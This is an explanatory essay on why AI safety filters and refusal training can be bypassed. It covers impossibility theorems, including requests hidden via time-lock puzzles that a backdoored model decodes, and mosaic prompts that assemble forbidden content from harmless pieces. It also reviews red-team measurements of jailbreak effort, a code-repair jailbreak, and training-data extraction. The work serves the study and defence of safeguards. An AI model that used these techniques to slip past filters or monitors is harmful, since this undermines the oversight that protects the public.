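Semantic rules can be impossible to apply correctly to every computer program, and chatbots often read and write programs. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. According to Rice's theorem (1953), every question about what a program does is undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

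Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can sort all texts correctly by meaning, because some texts are programs. To see why, suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the number 7306. For any program Q, a second program could run Q without showing its output and then print 7306. The second program would print the number only if Q stops, so the checker could tell whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

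They also acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about nearly every program people ask for. Antivirus software is useful despite the same limit. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the argument, adds that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably.

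### Answers in code

The next theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter receives the answer but not the code.

If a chatbot is allowed to say "heron" but not "otter", a user can tell it to swap the two words. The answer "heron" then means "otter" to that user, so a filter that judges meaning ought to block it. For any permitted text, there is some code in which it stands for a forbidden one. If a filter can't rule out any code and has to be right every time, its only consistent options are therefore to permit every text or none.

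This standard is very demanding. A filter that met it by blocking would have to withhold even a weather forecast, because someone might have agreed on a code with the chatbot. The assumption about the model is also strong, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a tool for running code can apply complicated transformations more reliably.

A user who explains the code in the prompt also reveals it to any filter that reads the prompt and answer together, as Anthropic's revised classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the all-or-nothing result doesn't cover such filters.

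### A forbidden whole from harmless pieces

Suppose a developer has told a chatbot to keep a four-digit number secret, and a filter blocks every answer that contains it. A user asks for one digit in each of four conversations and writes the digits down in order. The filter doesn't block these answers because each is only a single digit, and blocking all single digits would make the chatbot useless for arithmetic.

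Glukhov and colleagues call this approach "Mosaic Prompts". They write the forbidden whole as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces and S is the way they fit together. In the example, the pieces are the digits and S is their order.

Limiting the chatbot to two answers, "yes" and "no", wouldn't stop the leak either. Each answer can convey one bit, and 14 answers are enough to identify any four-digit number, because 14 bits can distinguish 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possibilities. In principle, the same method can extract any text the model is able to produce, so an output filter can only guarantee secrecy if the chatbot always gives the same reply. In practice, the method quickly becomes tedious, because a page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 16,000 answers.

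A filter on the prompts might catch questions about a secret number, because they are easy to recognise. Filtering is harder when each piece of a harmful request also has a legitimate use. For instance, some malicious programs consist largely of functions that ordinary programmers also need, so neither the prompts nor the answers have to contain anything objectionable. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In his fiction, robots forbidden to harm people can still poison someone if each carries out one innocent-looking step.

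However, the user has to know S. The alphabet contains the pieces of every secret message, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know the order of the letters. Someone who can divide a dangerous project into harmless tasks and assemble the results already has a good part of the expertise, so the chatbot adds less. This protection is incomplete because the model itself might explain how the pieces fit together, a possibility raised in the 2023 version of the argument.

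### Time-lock puzzles

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines how much computing power a filter needs. Its argument depends on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future".

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover without a password, but only after a set amount of work. A computer has to do the steps one after another, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Only the puzzle's maker has a shortcut.

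The 1996 puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two prime numbers to get n, chooses a starting number r and publishes both. To find the solution, a solver squares r a set number of times, t, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder from division by n. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, this gives

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

so the solution is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker, who knows the two primes, can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16 gives the solution immediately. In a real puzzle the primes are so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover them from n, and t can be in the billions. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, so the existence of time-lock puzzles remains an assumption, though a standard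 one in cryptography.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball and colleagues consider a filter that screens prompts and runs much faster than the model. The filter's developer can try out prompts on the model beforehand but can't look inside the model. A source G supplies harmless prompts, which must be varied. The filter has to let nearly all of them through, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would count as a success.

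They prove that for every such G, there is a model M′ and a way of producing harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from G's harmless ones.

1. An attacker encrypts a forbidden request, with the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
2. G is itself a language model, so it makes a random choice each time it picks a token. The attacker uses the bits from the first step to make those choices. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless one, perhaps a question about gardening, but its wording encodes the bits.
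3. M′ recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter that could quickly pick out these prompts could also tell a time-lock puzzle from random bits without doing the computation needed to solve it, which contradicts the assumption that this is impossible.

"Much faster" has a technical meaning here. If the model needs t steps to solve the puzzle, the theorem covers filters that can do about t^ε steps in sequence, for some ε below 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, such a filter could do only a million steps. The theorem therefore may not apply to a filter that can do a tenth, or even a hundredth, as many sequential steps as the model.

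The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), proves this theorem and four related ones. In the table, an "efficient" filter is one that can't do the enormous computations needed to break encryption.

| What the filter does | Filters the theorem covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
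| Screens prompts | All efficient filters | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse), and a secret key that the model shares with the attacker |
| Screens prompts | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption, and a model with its own public key, which the attacker uses |
| Rewrites prompts | Efficient filters that make only certain kinds of edit | A hidden watermark in the text that survives those edits |
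| Screens answers | All efficient filters, even ones that run longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that is extremely hard to recognise |

The two theorems that use keys apply to filters as strong as the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. That could happen if someone had planted a back door in the model.

The theorem on answers concerns a malicious model that hides something harmful inside an ordinary-looking reply. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. As an example of harm that is hard to recognise, they give a complex business plan for cutting costs that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. In the proof, unlocking the hidden content takes vastly more time than the model needed to write the reply, and only an idealised measure of harm can unlock it. A user would have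 the same difficulty as the filter in extracting usable instructions from such a reply, so the theorem has little bearing on plainly written answers to forbidden questions.

### Bringing out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider the model itself, without a filter around it. They treat its output as a mixture of two sources of text:

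P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. A score between −1 and +1 rates the behaviour in each sentence. The theorem has two main conditions:

- P₋ has to stay bad, so that its average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt.
- The two sources have to stay distinguishable. On average, each further sentence from P₋ must raise the logarithm of the odds that P₋ rather than P₊ wrote the text by more than some fixed amount β.

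Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

To prove this, Wolf and colleagues use a prompt made of text typical of P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β, so the model soon continues in the same manner, even if α is tiny.

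If β is 2, ε is 0.1 and α is one in a million, the formula gives about nine sentences. If safety training made α another million times smaller, the formula would give about 16, so an attacker would need only seven more sentences to bring out the behaviour. If training removed the behaviour completely, however, α would be zero and ln 1/α would be infinite, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer puts standing instructions before the user's prompt, the bound grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text overall, because each refusal makes the model more likely to keep refusing. If the developer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound grows by just (ln n)/β. With the numbers above, choosing from 1,000 answers would add between three and four sentences.

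They tried this on Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights, released in 2023. Since they could not extract P₋ from the model, they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used the text it generated as the prompt. The original model turned disagreeable after a few sentences of this text, close to the three they had estimated. Standing instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

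Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was only a fifth as large in a pretrained model without safety training. They therefore conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right text.

The theorem applies only if a model contains a source of text that stays bad whatever the prompt, and a model can give some tiny probability to almost any sentence without containing such a source. Adversarial training might teach a model to return to refusing even after a long stretch of bad text, and outsiders can't check whether GPT-6 Astra still fits the assumptions. The scores also rate behaviour rather than knowledge, so a badly behaved answer may still be made up, as some of DAN's were.

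### What the theorems leave out

A bypass can exist but take too much work to be practical. A combination lock with a million settings is useful even though anyone who tries them all can open it. Extracting a page of text through 16,000 yes-or-no answers is a similar case. The bound from Wolf and colleagues is more worrying because the prompt it describes is short, but it limits only the prompt's length, not the effort needed to find it. An attacker who can't see the model's weights must first find a substitute for P₋.

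In the construction by Ball and colleagues, producing a harmful prompt takes about as long as producing a harmless one. But the harmful prompt works on M′, a model the researchers designed to search every prompt for a hidden puzzle. In the 2025 version, they describe such models as "contrived and deliberately pathological". They defend the approach by pointing out that other weaknesses once looked artificial but later caused real damage, including a flaw that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

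That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT works like M′. The proof is most relevant to a regulator or company that wants one filter for any model, including models it can't inspect. OpenAI builds both the model and the filter, so it only needs a filter that works for its own models. It can also avoid training those models to solve hidden puzzles.

The time-lock theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as strong as the model, because such a filter can solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to make sure the filter was safe. These are fair points, but a filter only has to classify text, which is easier to test than answering every question well. The larger problem is cost, since running a second model of the same size on every message could roughly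 double the computing bill.

A filter that reads the model's activations might avoid this limit with less computation. The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, but OpenAI's activation classifiers read them. A model like M′ would have to decrypt a hidden request before answering it, and the request might then show up in its activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires both access to a model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. Whether a small classifier would recognise the request in the activations is an open question.

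The proofs also don't cover account-level monitoring. Their filter judges one prompt or answer at a time, but OpenAI can notice that the same person has asked for the first, second and third digits of a secret number. Glukhov and colleagues recommended user monitoring and access controls in 2023 for similar reasons. An attacker can respond by spreading the questions across different companies' chatbots, so that no company sees the whole pattern.

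The theorem shows only that no filter that uses little compute and has no access to the model's internals can protect every possible model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) slightly overstates this result in reporting that filtered systems like ChatGPT "can never be completely safe", though that may well be true.

### How much of the record they explain

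The argument that harmful results can be assembled from harmless pieces best fits the recorded harm, since the Iranian influence operation relied on requests that each looked ordinary. The formal version of this argument shows why a better classifier for single messages won't solve the problem.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem is a plausible explanation of the early role-play jailbreaks, and they cite ChatGPT jailbreaks in support of it. It explains later results less well. By November 2023, adding a familiar jailbreak made GPT-3.5 refuse even harmless questions, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory would predict. The theorem also cannot explain why Astra refuses so many more jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it allows for a bypass in both models.

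Glukhov and colleagues argue that sometimes the only way to find out what instructions will produce is to run the model. The Mindgard case, in which an innocent-looking prompt produced a gory picture, is an example. However, a gory picture is much easier to recognise than a hidden message.

The evidence for the time-lock theorem is weaker. Ball and colleagues tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and 66% to 88% in simple codes. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% in code. Undoing these codes takes hardly any computation, far less than solving a time-lock puzzle, so the failures look more like mismatched generalization than a lack of computing power.

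Filters also miss a great deal for ordinary reasons, as ShieldGemma's result on plain text shows. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 missed a much larger share of high-risk cases in cybersecurity than in biology, and a limit that applies equally to all filters can't explain that gap. OpenAI can probably reduce both miss rates considerably before reaching any limit these theorems establish.

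## How much effort a bypass takes today

Even if every filter has a bypass, the theorems don't show how long an attacker needs to find one. Testers estimate this by attacking a system and recording the hours or money they spend. Their estimates depend heavily on what they know about the safeguards and what they count as success, so two careful teams can reach very different conclusions about the same model.

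### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with leading AI companies to test their safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they found at least one in every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

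The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer model took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

This is a rough comparison of only two models. The 10 minutes exclude the work of first discovering the public weakness, but they are still a fair estimate of the time an attacker would have needed, since attackers can look up known weaknesses too. A developer who blocks all the published attacks forces the next attacker to find a new one, which probably explains much of the increase. For this comparison, the institute measured how often the models complied, which doesn't show whether a novice could have used the answers.

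### Differences between subjects and companies

Xander Davies, whose team at the institute carries out these tests, gave more figures in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Finding a universal jailbreak for one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric", but differences this large are unlikely to be measurement error.

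Public reports on jailbreaks seem to contradict each other partly because the effort required varies by subject. A company can truthfully report that its new model resists jailbreaks aimed at biological misuse for hours, and on the same day users can post offensive text that they got from it in minutes. Companies often build extra classifiers for only one kind of misuse. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to block, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Even within one subject, the institute's testers found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

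More capable models are, on average, only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks. The institute tested this with attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, comparing each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies said people once expected smarter models to become hard to jailbreak because they would understand what the attacker was doing. The effect of capability was small next to the 40-fold increase in attack time, which Davies attributes to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

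### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI reported in April 2026 that the institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. The jailbreak also worked in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final version stopped the attack because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

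Other outside experts attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the severe jailbreaks that these experts had found and OpenAI had verified. This doesn't show how long an expert would need to find another.

OpenAI arranged more extensive tests for GPT-5.6, which it released on 9 July 2026. Four private red-teaming organisations started work on 3 June and continued for over a month. They used a special connection that behaved like the product but also let them see how the safety reasoner reached its decisions and how the classifiers labelled each message. A real attacker would see only that no answer appeared, and would have to guess which layer had stopped it and why. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all of these organisations' findings before release.

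The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards between them. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. They also didn't seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

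OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a chip used for AI. Few attackers could afford such a search, but the institute's experts found their jailbreaks in far less time. The size of an automated search is therefore a poor guide to how long a skilled person needs.

OpenAI prepared six biology tasks as stand-ins for developing novel threats, which GPT-5.6 could not yet do. In an early test, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from red-teamers who attempted these tasks. This rate is per prompt, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have completed a whole task with the prompts that got through.

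GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals are much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so similar attacks would probably take longer against Astra. SecureBio's refusal rate for the whole system doesn't measure how much longer, because an attacker's time depends more on how hard it is to turn the remaining failures into a reusable method.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four companies' models. The team built attacks on the models from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

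They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 on each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than four. If an attack also passed a second round, they tried it on all 72 requests on the subject. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

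| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |

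The costs are what an attacker would pay the companies to use their models. They leave out the attacker's time and assume access to FAR.AI's software. The $58 is an average over many jailbreaks, some of them close variations of one another. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to find a first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

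For instance, with invented figures of 5 cents per attempt, 20 attempts per candidate and 50 candidates, the search would cost $50. The researchers' estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro across subjects other than biology. An attacker who skipped the cheap first check and tested every candidate thoroughly would pay several times as much. On cybersecurity, this raised the estimate for Gemini from $581 to about $6,200.

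In FAR.AI's technical report on its AI Security Leaderboard, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal for at least one subject. Neither the random nor the expert-designed attacks included a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 on every subject tested.

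The biology result may overstate Grok's resistance to jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, then compared its judgements with those of humans on 600 answers. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate may be lower for the strongest attacks, since the same method identified ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3.

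This error probably doesn't explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no successful jailbreaks.

Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, objected that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security". He has a point, because the researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the jailbreaks may have produced instructions that would fail in practice. But a more comprehensive test would include attacks that FAR.AI left out, and these could expose further weaknesses in Gemini. The existing results show that Google had not blocked many combinations of known techniques that failed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

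### What the $14,200 means

FAR.AI had no successes against GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so it could not calculate a cost and instead estimated a lower limit. Suppose a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p were 0.3%, this chance would be about 5%, so 1,000 failures give 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. An attacker drawing at random would then need more than 330 candidates on average to find a universal jailbreak.

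This reasoning applies only to random draws from the same collection of techniques, so it doesn't cover an expert with a new idea. The limit is also no help in comparing the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, because it is $14,200 for both models on every subject. It is also $14,200 for biology on Grok and Gemini.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In very different tests, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, while FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 attacks.

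| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Experts who changed their approach after each result | Software that sent prepared attacks |
| Access | Policy wording, classifier labels and the safety reasoner's reasoning | The ordinary programming interface |
| Task | Cyber requests, including long tasks with many steps | Single requests, sometimes with a prepared follow-up, on five subjects |
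| Version | Versions before the release, which OpenAI improved between rounds | The released model, in the week of 13 July |

The attackers' freedom to adapt was probably the most important difference. FAR.AI excluded methods that revise an attack after seeing the model's response, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards, where fixed attacks stop making progress. One excluded method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, comes from a group that includes Davies. Even the 500 expert-designed attacks were fixed in advance, and the red-teamer didn't tailor them to particular models.

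The institute's extra access must also have helped, although OpenAI doesn't separate its effect from that of the experts' skill. Someone who can read the monitor's reasoning can see why it blocked an answer and change only the part of the attack that triggered the block. An outsider might need many more attempts, and each could add to the evidence against their account.

Before the release, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, so FAR.AI tested a system with those repairs in place. The institute expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks, so the repairs alone probably don't explain FAR.AI's result.

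The institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5 before the model's release in April. FAR.AI tried its fixed attacks on the model in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, but the same pattern on two models suggests that fixed attacks miss weaknesses that skilled people can find.

The two results are also compatible on cost. At $500 an hour, a rate invented for this example, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000. That is far less than $14,200, but it pays for a different kind of search. FAR.AI's limit shows how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists people who recombine known techniques. The institute's tests better indicate what a skilled team could do, especially one that learned how the safeguards work.

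### The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

Claude Fable 5 also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but it had a known jailbreak of another kind. According to *GPT-5.6*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to repair code. The request was defensive, but finding a flaw to fix it involves much of the same work as finding it to exploit it.

For half of the requests in FAR.AI's test, the researchers chose information with little or no legitimate use, and they avoided requests that simple rewording could make harmless. These choices make the results easier to score, because a correct system should refuse every request. But they leave out the cases that are hardest for a cybersecurity safeguard, where the same answer helps both a defender and an attacker.

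Anthropic can't close this gap completely without making Claude worse at writing secure software. Mowshowitz thinks the jailbreak was probably not a practical problem, and cites OpenAI's argument that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. An attacker with a list of a program's flaws still has to find a target that uses the program, break in unnoticed and do damage there. But a model that helps with the hardest step may make the whole attack feasible for someone who can manage the rest.

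### The case for raising the cost

The institute's main argument for stronger safeguards applies even if they eventually fail. Once one company has built a model with a dangerous ability, better methods make it cheaper for others to build a similar one, and some of them won't protect it well. Good safeguards on the leading models can delay when the ability becomes cheap and widely available to malicious users. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

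Defenders can use the delay safeguards create to prepare. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at using them in real attacks. If safeguards slow attackers for a few months while defenders use the same model to repair widely used programs, fewer flaws will remain when the safeguards fail. This argument is strongest for software, which developers can often repair within days. Preparing for a biological attack may require new vaccines or detection equipment, which take much longer.

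A single serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially.

The effort needed to get ChatGPT through a prohibited task with many steps depends on what happens after a failed jailbreak attempt. Suppose a task has ten steps and each attempt works half the time. If a single failure ends the whole task, perhaps because OpenAI bans the account, the attacker will have to start 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times on average to complete it. If the attacker can simply retry the failed step, the task takes about 20 attempts on average. Effort therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps mainly because of account bans or other penalties for failure. If attackers can retry freely, it grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

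An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak at every step, so OpenAI concentrates on blocking this kind. Earlier research found that jailbreaks reduced models' abilities, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable. OpenAI's own test is consistent with the newer work, since its universal jailbreak hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score on cybersecurity tasks.

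### The case that one bypass is enough

The opposing view is that attackers need to succeed only once. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and 100 people then use it, the effort averages about four minutes per user. The institute expects that a novice would take much longer than the expert, but this offers little protection once someone has shared the method, because its users need none of the expert's skill.

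At least one armed group appears to share methods in this way. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, refers to Cambridge research on the terrorist group Boko Haram. The researchers found that the group had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells trained one another in jailbreaking. The group deliberately learned to get around safeguards, whereas the ChatGPT influence campaigns mostly needed only ordinary writing help.

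Attackers can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Someone who fails with GPT-5.6 Sol might turn to Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak for chemical threats at about $100. OpenAI's investment in safeguards protects the public only to the extent that its model offers help that less protected models can't match. For biology, switching may have helped less, because FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

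OpenAI's cyber threat model includes criminal groups and medium-sized states, which can easily pay an expert for six hours of work. They would lack the institute's special access and might need weeks instead, but a state could afford that too.

But the more people use a jailbreak, the more likely OpenAI is to notice and block it. OpenAI has a team for responding quickly to new jailbreaks and continues its automated search after release. A group that keeps its method private can use it for longer, but fewer people benefit from the work of finding it. How useful a universal jailbreak is therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI detects it, but the published tests measure only how long it takes to find one.

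The two positions also assume different kinds of harm. Making bypasses harder can work well against a long intrusion into a protected network, because OpenAI can stop the attacker at any step, but it protects less well against a single answer that is dangerous by itself. OpenAI assumes that building a biological weapon takes repeated help. This is plausible for a novice, but a trained biologist might be missing only one piece of information, and OpenAI's threat model also covers experts.

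For now, the effort required seems high enough to stop most people who act alone and have no experience with jailbreaks, at least on the best-protected subjects. It stops organised groups much less reliably. Davies expects determined attackers to use more sophisticated methods over time, because his own team has developed better ones each time the companies improved their defences.

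## Why a refused answer is still in the model

A jailbreak for a chemistry question doesn't need to contain any chemistry. If ChatGPT answers accurately without searching the web, the chemistry must have come from the model's weights. An attacker can therefore gain a lot from a few hours of expert work, because the expert has to get past the safeguards but doesn't have to teach the model anything.

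### Suppression and removal

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things people can mean by taking information out of a model. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the model's weights. Suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in the output. Classifiers suppress content without changing the weights. Refusal training does change the weights, but developers judge it by the model's answers, and it guarantees nothing about what the weights still encode.

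Bogen and colleagues also distinguish between observed and latent information. Observed information is data that the training program explicitly presents to the model, such as a sentence in a document. Latent information appears in no document, but the model can derive it from patterns it has learned. One document may mention that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model trained on both may work out that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Latent information can be wrong, since Carlos might join by video call.

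A developer can search the training data for observed information, delete it and train a new model on the rest. Latent information is much harder to target. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry curriculum, and a developer who deleted all school chemistry would lose far more than intended. But for a developer worried about weapons, deleting the documents that state dangerous information isn't enough if the model can still derive it from others.

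### A test with one telephone number

Suppressing an answer makes the model unlikely to give it in response to the prompts the developer tried. To count as removed, the answer must stay unlikely for every prompt, both before and after a little further training, and someone who reads the model's internal states must also be unlikely to recover it. The prompts and the further training must not contain the answer, because any capable model can repeat a fact that someone has just supplied.

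Suppose a model has memorised a page of a novel in which a character called Mara Quill gives her telephone number as 555-0173. North American telephone companies reserve the numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 for fiction. A model that was not trained on this page, but has learned the pattern from other novels, would guess the right number about once in 100 attempts, so "low" here means about 1%.

The developer now trains the model to decline questions about Quill's number. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

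| How a tester looks for the number | Model that learned to refuse | Model that never saw the page |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.1% | 1% |
| Unusual prompt that the developer did not try | 60% | 1% |
| Program that reads the activations when Quill's name appears | 95% | 1% |
| Direct question after brief training on other characters' numbers | 80% | 1% |

A developer who only asks the direct question can't tell whether the model has memorised the number. The model's score of 0.1% is lower than that of the model that never saw the page, but a model that declines all questions about telephone numbers would score the same whether or not it had memorised this one. The other three rows distinguish the two cases. In the last row, the extra training can't have taught the model Quill's number, so it must have weakened the refusal.

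It is easier to show that a model fails this test than to show that it passes. A single prompt that regularly produces the number proves that the model holds it, but nobody can try every prompt. Even a model that really passes will sometimes guess the number by luck. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a developer can delete all the data on a real telephone number and still get a model that generates it from what it has learned about numbers in general.

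### Memorised text in ChatGPT

The best evidence from ChatGPT itself concerns information that appeared in its training data. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, seemed to reveal almost none of this data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first tried a method that had extracted training data from other models. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens they obtained belonged to long passages copied from the web.

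They then found a type of prompt that made the model stop replying in its usual chat style and output training text about 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages word for word, the longest over 4,000 characters. Some passages came from novels, research papers and computer code. Memorised personal details, such as telephone numbers or addresses, appeared in 16.9% of the outputs the researchers checked for them.

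OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's outputs with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, which are very unlikely to occur by chance. This method misses passages outside their collection. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found copies of 150, compared with 70 in the collection, so the true number of recovered passages may be about twice their count.

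A further experiment resembles the telephone number test. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced and gave it the beginning of each. It continued with the correct next 50 tokens in only 3.5% of cases, although it had already output all of these passages in response to another prompt. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%. Anyone who had tested ChatGPT only with natural prompts would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

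Nasr and colleagues infer that the model memorised the text during pretraining and that fine-tuning left most of it in place. They consider this plausible because pretraining often lasts far longer than fine-tuning.

A complete inventory of what a model has memorised is hard to make, even for an open model whose training data anyone can search. The researchers looked for memorised passages in one such model, GPT-Neo, by prompting it with the text that came before each passage and by generating huge amounts of text from unrelated prompts. Both methods found the same 1,799 passages in the sample. The first found another 3,211, and the second found 618 that the first had missed.

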